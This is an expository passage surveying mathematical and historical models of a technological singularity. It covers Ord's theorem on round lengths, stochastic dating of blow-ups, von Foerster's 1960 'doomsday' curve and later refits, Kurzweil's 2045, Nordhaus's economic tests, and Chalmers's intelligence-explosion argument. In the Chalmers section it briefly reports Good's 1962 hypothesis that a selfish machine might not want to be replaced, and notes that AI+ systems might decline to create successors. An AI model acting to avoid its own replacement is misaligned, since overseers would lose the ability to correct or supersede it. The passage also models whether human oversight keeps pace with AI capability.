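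Fourteen years later, Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge, their speed follows −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0 but might look exponential shortly before then. Moravec thought his assumption about speed was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. Speed still became infinite in finite time under considerably weaker assumptions, but not when it grew only in proportion to knowledge.

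Economists reach the same power rule from a standard model of research, in which new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way, and β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so there is no singularity. But if AI does the research, a more efficient AI also means more researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. The exponent on A then rises to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Estimates of the "returns to research effort" measure the ratio λ/β, also written as r, which is above 1 exactly when this exponent is.

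Sandberg concludes that singularities are generic in models with increasing returns, so it is no surprise that many models contain one. Finding a singularity in another model is therefore weak evidence about the world. The important question is whether returns are actually increasing and will continue to increase.

### Rounds of improvement

These equations assume that every improvement immediately speeds up research. In practice, an AI lab trains a system, the system helps to build a successor, and only then can the successor help with the next one. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but a round of AI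 development may last months or years.

Suppose first that every round takes the same time. Ord replaces the continuous rule with

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ),

where Aₙ is capability after n rounds. This can never produce a singularity, however fast f grows, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount. If f(A) is A², the continuous rule reaches infinity, whereas the rule with rounds gives a double exponential.

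Now let the rounds vary in length. Write Tₙ for the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The round lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the round lengths have an infinite total, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, so A is still finite then. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. If the round lengths have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one, infinitely many rounds finish before a fixed date, and together they raise A past every level.

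Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Ord imagines a process that multiplies A by 2^A in every round, with rounds that shorten as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. A grows extremely fast, but the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity. In a second process, A gains only 1, then ½, then ⅓ and so on, but the nth round takes 1/n^1.01. These rounds shorten only slightly faster, yet their total time is finite. Since A still grows without limit, this process does have a singularity.

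Ord illustrates the role of the generation time with a simplified version of Solomonoff's idea. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They now run on computers that are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, by which time the speed is infinite. But suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips:

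| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished at year, no floor | Finished at year, three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 3.9375 | 4.25 |

With the floor, computers are 32 times as fast at year 4 instead of infinitely fast. After that, speed grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year. An observer at year 3.75 would have seen the same history in both cases.

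Some floor on the doubling time seems unavoidable. Without one, the sixtieth doubling in this example would take about a tenth of a nanosecond, the time light takes to travel three centimetres. Ord notes that feedback loops in AI research take decades for a new chip-making technology, months for training a better model, and seconds for improving the software around a model. He expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the rest of the process doesn't change. This is a plausible engineering judgement rather than part of his theorem. He therefore suggests a sequence in which growth is exponential at human speed, then super-exponential while rounds get shorter, then exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off.

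The generation time is easy to confuse with the doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. If the rounds keep a fixed length but bring ever larger proportional gains, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without any singularity.

None of this implies that progress will be slow, or that fast progress would be safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, every year would bring a decade of progress.

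### Dating the singularity in a model

Suppose that the power rule is exactly right and everyone agrees on the numbers. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, show that the date can still be surprisingly hard to pin down. For illustration they use an exponent of 1.39 and a starting "doubling time" of 4.5 months, which can mean any of three things:

- A would double in 4.5 months if it kept growing in a straight line at its present speed. The singularity then comes after 11.5 months.
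- A would double in 4.5 months if its percentage growth rate stayed constant. The singularity comes after 16.7 months.
- A really does double in 4.5 months, speeding up as it goes. The singularity comes after 19.0 months.

The last date is about 65 per cent later than the first, and the only difference is what "doubling time" means.

Li and colleagues then make progress random. New ideas arrive at unpredictable moments, more often as A rises, and each idea multiplies A by a fixed factor. In this model, randomness doesn't change whether there is a singularity, but it makes the date uncertain, much more so when progress comes from a few big breakthroughs than from many small ones. If each idea improves A by 1 per cent, the singularity arrives after 15.5 to 17.9 months with 90 per cent probability. If each idea doubles A, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

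In this model, uncertainty about the singularity's date shrinks as it approaches, but not relative to the time remaining. With ideas that double A, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always about 37 per cent of its expected value, or 3.7 months when the singularity is expected in ten months and 3.7 days when it is expected in ten days. To be 95 per cent sure of completing a twelve-month response in time, people would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, so they would already be too late for that level of confidence.

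All this assumes that the forecaster knows the exponent, r. The waiting time is proportional to 1/(r − 1), so a forecaster who is sure that r is above 1, but can't rule out values very close to 1, should expect an infinite wait on average, even though the singularity is certain to come. With one illustrative spread of exponents, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 7 per cent chance that the wait will exceed ten years. The expected date is therefore a poor summary of the forecast, and a median or a range is better.

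Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. Their idealised observer sees every idea arrive, knows in advance exactly what both kinds of growth would look like, and makes one decision with a 5 per cent chance of error. If each idea improves A by 1 per cent, the decision takes 130 ideas and about 6.6 months, leaving ten months on average before the singularity. If each idea doubles A, it takes nine ideas and more than 17 months, leaving under two months. If each idea multiplies A by ten, the observer has little more than a week left. Real observers would probably do worse, because they see research papers, experiments and product releases instead of a clean record of ideas.

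Even perfect detection of acceleration wouldn't establish that a singularity was coming. Jafari and colleagues propose testing the runaway hypothesis by estimating the exponent from records of power use, bandwidth and benchmark scores. Ord objects that the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, while measurements cover only the levels reached so far. For example, if monthly growth is 10, then 20, then 30 per cent, and keeps rising by ten points a month, A is still finite on every date. Ord counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he is right that it can't settle whether one will happen without an assumption about the rest of the curve. Jafari and colleagues have a stronger argument when they use limits on power and cooling to rule out a singularity, because a limit that really holds also applies to the later part of the curve.

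Delay has a stronger effect than randomness. Li and colleagues consider a model in which each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI systems doing the research. Any such delay, however short, removes the singularity, whatever the exponent. With a three-month delay, growth over the next three months depends only on systems that already exist, so it is finite, and the same is true of each three months after that. Growth is still extremely fast. In the long run, the number of digits in A doubles about every 6.4 months, which takes A from a thousand to a million to a trillion in little over a year. The result assumes that all feedback is delayed, and might not hold if some improvements took effect immediately.

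### When only the measure becomes infinite

A quantity can reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works between mistakes. If it fails once in a hundred tasks, it completes about a hundred tasks per failure, and if it fails once in a million, about a million. If it stops failing, the average is infinite. A graph of time between failures would shoot up to a singularity, while a graph of the percentage of correct answers would reach 100 per cent on the same day and rise no further.

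Physicists call this a coordinate singularity because it comes from the choice of measure and disappears when they choose a better one. An essential singularity remains whatever measure they use. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of his coordinates, unlike the singularity at the centre.

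Taking logarithms doesn't remove a singularity, since log A becomes infinite whenever A does. But it can turn exponential growth into a straight line, so whether growth is super-exponential may depend on the scale even if the presence of a singularity doesn't. A measure can mislead if it can become infinite while other abilities stay limited. Ord includes among such measures the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete half the time. A system with an infinite time horizon would never fail on tasks of the kind in the test, but it might still be poor at learning or original thought.

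The scale that Jafari and colleagues propose has the opposite problem. They score a system by how far it has reduced its errors on a set of benchmarks, and they assume that each benchmark has a floor below which errors cannot fall. If those floors are irreducible, the score has a finite maximum, so capability on that scale can't go to infinity, whatever happens in the world. For example, a system that starts with twice the minimum error on every task can gain at most about 0.69 of their units.

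### Infinity and human survival

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes intelligence will really become infinite. Li and colleagues report that the working paper on which they based their model also treats "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the model breaks down. Sandberg compares growth models with theories of gravity, whose infinities mark where the theories stop applying. He names only one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory that a collapsing universe would end in a state of infinite information. A modeller's t* is therefore best read as the latest time by which something left out of the equation must limit growth. That could be a shortage of energy, a minimum generation time or a limit on intelligence itself, and it might take effect long before t*.

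So if S is a literal infinity in some essential measure of capability, its probability is practically zero. The term P(E | S) × P(S) in the formula for the probability of extinction is then also practically zero, and any risk comes from worlds without a mathematical singularity.

A forecaster could replace infinity with a finite threshold, such as Solomonoff's hundredfold increase. Observers could check whether growth had passed it if people agreed on the measure. But growth doesn't need a singularity to pass a finite threshold. In the first example above, where A initially grows at 10 per cent a year, the hyperbola reaches 100 after 9.9 years and the plain exponential after 46. The singularity affects when the threshold comes, and any danger to people depends on what a hundredfold increase would do. Solomonoff discussed those effects separately from his equations, imagining a hundred years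 of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to fusion bombs and lasers, arriving within a single year. He also thought intelligent machines might help people to understand new technologies and predict their effects.

In Solomonoff's equation, people contribute a constant 1 to c, the size of the research community. Once c reaches 100, they supply 1 per cent of the research, and c would follow almost the same curve whether they kept working, retired or died. In the equation that three scientists fitted to world population in 1960, the number of people itself goes to infinity, which is the opposite of extinction.

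Li and colleagues give a more direct example of why a singularity doesn't determine whether oversight keeps up with AI. They add a second quantity, the ability of people and their tools to oversee AI, and assume that AI systems help improve it too. With some exponents, capability becomes infinite in finite time, but oversight pulls further ahead of it. In another version, researchers divert so much effort to oversight that capability grows only exponentially, yet oversight still falls behind because it responds too weakly to the extra effort. The equations don't show whether more oversight of this kind would keep people safe.

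## The Singularity as a break in economic and social history

People have usually tried to date the next historical break, a sharp change in the pace of economic or social life, by fitting a curve to a long record of population or output and finding the year in which the curve becomes infinite. The best-known of these dates, 13 November 2026, has now passed.

### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each fly leaves fewer surviving offspring as the bottle fills up, and the population levels off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might differ because they can talk to one another and cooperate. A larger population could form more effective coalitions against the dangers of nature, and so might grow at a higher percentage rate than a smaller one.

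The three authors, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, tested this on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They had left out any estimates that seemed to be copied from others. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. Since the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles roughly whenever the time left until 2026.87 halves. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 34 years. In 2016 it would take between five and six. At 2026.87 the population is infinite.

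That decimal falls in the middle of November. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The stated error was 5.5 years in either direction. Von Foerster and his co-authors also ran the curve backwards for fun and found that the population would have been one person about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age astronomers then gave the universe.

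The table compares the formula, calculated for the start of each year, with the actual population.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 |

The formula seemed to work for more than thirty years after publication. In 1994, halfway to the date, the population was still slightly ahead of it, according to *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms). But the growth rate had diverged from the formula much earlier. The formula implies growth of about 1.7 per cent a year in 1968, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and then fell by half, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020). By 1979 the formula required faster growth than the world has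 ever had, but the population was then so far above the predicted level that the prediction took another fifteen years or so to overtake it.

This probably explains why people disagree about when the prediction failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts the visible divergence in the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern puts it around 1993, in an interview for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

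Population growth fell below the curve because people had fewer children. Von Foerster and his co-authors had calculated that a stable population would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They thought a control mechanism to keep it there, which they called a "peoplo-stat", would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Without any such worldwide mechanism, the global birth rate has fallen to roughly half its 1960 level, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026).

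One reply is that von Foerster and his co-authors never expected the date to come true. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, reports in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he meant it as a tongue-in-cheek argument for acting on population growth. The paper's subtitle is also conditional: the population will approach infinity if it keeps growing as it has for two thousand years. This is a fair defence of von Foerster, but it doesn't make the curve a good forecast. The paper also claims that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and expresses considerable confidence that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations.

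The forecast fails even if we move its date to 2032, the end of its error range. With the other constants unchanged, the formula gives 19.5 billion people for 2023, more than twice the real number. We can tell that the forecast failed because its quantity and date were defined exactly, which made it easy to test but was no reason to believe it.

The forecast was also a strange basis for predicting extinction, because nothing in its equation describes people dying from overcrowding. The deaths appear only in the paper's text, which says that at the singularity "the clever population annihilates itself" and that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death. Two weeks later, Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

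### Why the curve fitted, and why it stopped

Critics complained that the formula was suspiciously simple and had no model behind it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a model in 1993, which *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) summarises. Kremer assumed that people live at subsistence level, so extra output supports more people instead of making existing people richer. He also assumed that a larger population has more ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Together these assumptions make the population's percentage growth rate proportional to its size, which is the power rule with an exponent of 2.

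Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate was roughly proportional to population. The model also predicts that technology advances faster in isolated regions with more people, which fits the historical ranking of regions by technology, with Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. These results are much better support for the curve than a close fit to 24 numbers.

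In the twentieth century, extra output stopped leading to extra people. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that if ideas get harder to find, an economy needs a growing population just to keep growth steady, and growth accelerates only if more output leads to more people. On this view, it's no surprise that growth hasn't sped up since 1880. Extra output could speed up growth again if it could buy artificial researchers, as in Solomonoff's model, but a curve fitted to human births can't be used to predict when that might happen.

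*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the 1960 curve as an approximation that holds only while the feedback is weak, and so fails near its own singularity. This failure can't explain why real growth slowed down, because the exact equation in this derivation grows even faster than the approximation.

### Later fits and later dates

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with data up to the late 1990s, adding world output and share prices. They had trouble estimating the date because quite different curves fitted almost equally well. Curves with the singularity set in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all fitted population reasonably well. When they estimated the date from the data using a simple power law, they got 2078. Adding oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches moved the date for population to about 2056. Their final estimate was 2052, give or take ten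 years, although changing the formula had moved the date by more than twenty years.

They knew that population growth had been slowing since 1970, and argued that this was to be expected. A coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster until friction suddenly stops it, and they thought humanity might similarly be entering the transition to a new regime. The analogy is good, but it makes the theory hard to test. Population data can't count against the theory if faster growth is evidence that a singularity is approaching and slower growth is evidence that it has nearly arrived.

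They didn't claim to know what the new regime would be. Their scenarios include a severe recession as the Earth's ecosystems fail, a stable society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the colonisation of other planets, perhaps by "some evolved form of humans". So the same date could mark a collapse, a peaceful levelling-off or the beginning of a succession.

Yakovenko fitted the curve again with data up to 2023 and found that it works only from about 1700 to 2000. The curve reaches its singularity in 2030, but the population has grown more slowly than the curve predicts since 2000. He therefore replaced the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The peak is only 2 per cent above the 2023 population. The world's population hadn't begun to fall when his data ended, so the predicted decline comes from the formula he chose,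 which is nearly symmetrical around its peak. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier used a formula in which the population levels off. Yakovenko argues that Kapitza's formula fits the data worse, but a good fit to past growth is weak evidence that a formula predicts the later decline correctly.

Roodman used data on gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. To allow for accidents such as the Black Death, he built a model in which growth tends to accelerate but also varies at random, and simulated thousands of possible histories. Infinite output was almost inevitable in the model, with a 1 in 10^69 chance of avoiding it, although he had hoped that randomness would make it merely possible. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

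| Fit | Data | Year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, about AD 1 to 1958 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple power law | Population, AD 0 to 1998 | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette, final estimate | Population, output and share prices | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 ± 16 |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |

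Roodman's range covers random events and uncertainty about his model's parameters, but, as he says, it doesn't cover the possibility that the model has the wrong form. He checked for that by fitting the model to the data before each date and measuring how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, and all four figures since 1990 were low, so the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated recent growth.

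Roodman also tried a version in which growth uses up natural resources. Output took off as before, then collapsed when resources ran out. He concludes that the infinities are a sign of instability, and that the world economy might spike, plunge or do something more complicated. He seems to me to read the mathematics correctly, but his conclusion doesn't predict when any of this would happen.

These curves contain no historical break. On the 1960 curve, growth speeds up in the same smooth way in every century, and no year stands out until the one in which the curve reaches infinity. Hanson read the same kind of data as a series of steps. Johansen and Sornette report that he fitted world output with three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the one before. Roodman's surprising result for the nineteenth century fits these steps better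 than it fits a smooth curve. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so another hundredfold step would make it double about every ten weeks. But only two such steps have occurred, far too few to show when a third is due.

### Kurzweil's 2045

Kurzweil set the Singularity in 2045 by extrapolating computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* he argued for a "law of accelerating returns", that each generation of technology provides better tools for making the next. He expected a thousand dollars to buy about 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, his estimate for all human brains combined. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on such machines, it would add a billion times that capacity every year.

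An observer could check most of this calculation, which is an advantage over the claim that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". But the calculation is about computing power. It gives the date of a historical break only if that much computing power transforms society, and Kurzweil needs a separate argument for that.

Kurzweil also charted major events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the events to fit this pattern. Kurzweil replied with a chart that combined fifteen lists by different people and showed the same pattern.

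That answers the charge that he chose the events himself, but all fifteen lists could share a bias. People remember recent events in more detail and think them more important. Suppose a historian picks one event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between events shrink tenfold each time and converge on the year the historian is writing. A historian who picked events the same way in 1900 would have found the gaps converging on 1900. The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in 2006, arguing that the Singularity is always near on such a chart.

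Johansen and Sornette also cite a list of economic crises in Western civilisation because it puts the singularity in 2080, give or take 30 years, which is close to their own date. The list has the same weakness. It has two entries for ancient Egypt, 2,100 years apart, four for Great Britain between 1775 and 1935, and none for China. Egypt probably had more crises than that, and Britain probably has more entries because we know more about its history. Even on this list, the last four gaps between crises are 55, 50, 55 and 40 years, so the crises were hardly accelerating towards a singularity.

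Theodore Modis, a physicist who had assembled many of the lists that Kurzweil used, also objected to the extrapolation. He argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, so milestones should eventually become less frequent. But no one can tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off, so his argument is stronger against Kurzweil's date than against the Singularity ever happening.

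### Nordhaus's tests

Computers have improved enormously without an obvious effect on the growth rate of the whole economy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compares Kurzweil's expectations with American growth since the early 2000s and finds only two years above 3.5 per cent: 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil discussed the missing productivity growth as a puzzle in his 2024 book.

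In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) proposed a way to tell whether this might change. He points out that people need physical goods such as food, and that production needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. The outcome therefore depends on how easily information technology can replace those other inputs. If businesses respond to cheaper computers by spending a *larger* share of their money on them, economists call computers an elastic substitute for labour. Computers then take over a growing share of production, including the production of computers, and growth accelerates without limit. If the share of spending shrinks instead, the work that computers can't do limits growth, and further improvements in computers eventually add very little.

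In one simulation, Nordhaus kept the number of workers constant, let technology improve capital by 10 per cent a year, and made capital a moderately elastic substitute for labour. Growth went off his chart after about 70 years. He then looked for six signs of this process in American data:

| Sign | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital is an elastic substitute for labour | Too close to the borderline to tell | Ambiguous |
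| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Rising overall, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Positive |
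| Statistics are hiding gains, which would show up in other industries | No broad acceleration in other industries | Negative |

In Nordhaus's simulation, annual growth passes 20 per cent, his threshold for the Singularity, at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80 per cent. At its recent rate of increase, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information technology's share of capital would take more than a century to get that high. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near.

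The tests are much better than fitting a curve to total output, because they check for the mechanism and most of them could have come out positive or negative. They are less convincing as predictions of when a Singularity would happen. Nordhaus projected the two positive trends in a straight line, although the theory he was testing predicts that they will accelerate. His data also end in 2014 or 2015, before the present generation of AI. He saw no reason why the ease of replacing labour should stay constant, and an AI that could suddenly do most office work would change it quickly. A negative result therefore shows that the process was not visible in 2015, but is much weaker evidence about 2035.

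### How fast is explosive?

Nordhaus's 20 per cent is one of several thresholds. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30 per cent a year. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative" AI by growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the current rate. At 20 per cent a year the world economy doubles in just under four years, and at 30 per cent in a little over two and a half.

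Thresholds like these give an observer something to measure. Roodman's model gives an even chance that growth will reach 30 per cent by 2043, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. A complete resolution criterion would also have to say what counts as output and whether a single year is enough, since a rebound from a severe slump could produce one year of high growth. Roodman suggests that if AI systems are doing the accounts in a century's time, they may include the welfare of artificial minds.

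None of the thresholds depends on who receives the output. In Nordhaus's simulation, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, yet wages are rising by 200 per cent a year by year 80, because a tiny share of an enormous economy is still a lot. The rising wages are no evidence that workers would survive, because he fixed their number in advance and nothing the machines did could change it. He also describes the Singularity as the point at which humans become economically superfluous, meaning that they make no difference to economic performance. If that were literally true, growth would be 30 per cent with or without people, so we couldn't tell from the growth statistics whether anyone was still alive.

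### The four tests

Without further detail, "a historical break" could mean infinite population, 20 per cent growth, a billionfold increase in computing power or a collapse. The end of accelerating population growth around 1970 was also a sharp break with the preceding centuries, but nobody calls it the Singularity.

A break is fairly easy to recognise if someone has set a numerical threshold. Von Neumann's version is harder to recognise because he said only that human affairs as we know them could not continue. A farmer from 1700 might well have said that about life in 1900. Even a large break can take a long time to confirm. In Roodman's test, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, which could have been chance. Chance became an unlikely explanation only with the figures for 1870 and 1913, and by then the Industrial Revolution was over a century old.

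Evidence can change the estimated date of the Singularity but so far has not settled it. The fitted dates range from 2026 to 2080 and depend as much on the choice of formula as on the data. Nordhaus's signs are more useful because they could change before growth does.

Farming and industry both led to far more people, and the population has grown about fourteenfold since the 1690s, but both new economies still needed people to run them. Nordhaus uses aircraft to illustrate the difference between needing fewer workers and needing none. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, whereas going from one to none removes the pilot from the calculation. If the next break removes the need for human workers, the first two are poor evidence that people will do well out of it. They aren't evidence of human extinction either, since an economy that doesn't need human workers might still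 provide for people.

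## The Singularity as an intelligence explosion

Unlike a historical break, which could have any cause, an intelligence explosion would result from AI's own contribution to AI research. Critics can therefore challenge each step of the mechanism instead of arguing about the shape of a curve. They can also ask what exactly would grow, because there is no agreed way to measure intelligence.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

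Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) argues that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Good called such a machine ultraintelligent and thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided they could keep the first machine under control. He favoured building one, and a page of his quotations on organism.earth includes the claim that human survival depends on doing so early.

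In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) spelled out a step that Good left implicit. The first ultraintelligent machine would be built by humans but would be better than they are at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine than any humans could build, and so one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

A series of ever better machines is not necessarily an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a process in which each gain is half the size of the one before. If intelligence starts at 1 and rises by ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and so on, the machines improve forever without reaching 2.

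### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that opponents could see which claim they would have to deny. A commentator for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, heard him present it as a talk and complained that he refused to define his terms. He defines them in the published paper:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
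- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

Each line also carries the condition "absent defeaters", which sets aside certain obstacles, such as a nuclear war.

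Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so several decades could pass between AI+ and AI++ without proving him wrong. He concludes that superintelligence will arrive, but if it arrives slowly, the people living through it might not notice anything they would call an explosion.

He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

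The second premise depends on people first building AI with what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Copying a brain isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. A learning program is a better candidate, because its designers can improve the learning algorithm or train the program for longer.

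The third premise is Good's argument, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Chalmers's argument needs proportionate gains to continue only for enough generations to reach AI++.

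The thesis also doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If each one takes a year, those 49 generations take 49 years, and growth is an ordinary exponential. Chalmers expects later generations to be quicker because they will run on faster hardware, but he treats a "speed explosion" as a logically separate idea, since machines' speed and intelligence could each increase without the other.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives: people might decide not to build AI+, governments might prevent it, or AI+ systems might decline to create successors. Good noticed this last problem in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself and suggested letting it improve itself instead. Chalmers thought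 motives were the most likely obstacle. When he discussed them with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first.

Chalmers deliberately does not count everything that prevents superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost trivial. But he admits that the boundary is blurry. A shortage of resources, for example, could be classed as a defeater or as a sign that the ability to build a better system never existed. If superintelligence hasn't arrived in 500 years, a defender of his argument could still attribute its absence to a defeater. His conclusion becomes a forecast only when someone also estimates how likely the defeaters are.

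### What would explode?

Phrases such as "10 per cent more intelligent" assume that minds can be ranked by intelligence and measured on a numerical scale. Ord explains why people lack both the ranking and the scale. People disagree about the ranking because they disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, defines it as the ability to learn many skills efficiently, so a system that can do more tasks might still be less intelligent than one that learns from fewer examples.

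Even people who agreed on the order would need a scale. Chess players have Elo ratings, on which every 400 points of difference multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise by about 78 per cent a year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions fit the same games, and Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is natural.

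Chalmers recognised that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that match people's intuitions well enough for the conclusion to be interesting. We can judge intuitively that a person is much more intelligent than a mouse, but not whether the ratio is ten or ten million. Bostrom's model also needs a measure of intelligence, because it sets the rate at which intelligence rises equal to the effort put into design divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify.

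Chalmers gives a better answer by leaving intelligence out. If having more of some ability G, such as programming, makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with more G, then G explodes. Any other ability H, such as a form of scientific reasoning, also explodes if large enough gains in G always bring gains in H. An observer can test programming ability without defining intelligence.

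A forecast about humanity's future needs separate evidence for each ability that matters to people. Chalmers lists the abilities to do science, create weapons, take over the world, bring about world peace and be happy, and says it is a substantive question whether any of them would rise along with G, the self-amplifying capacity in his argument.

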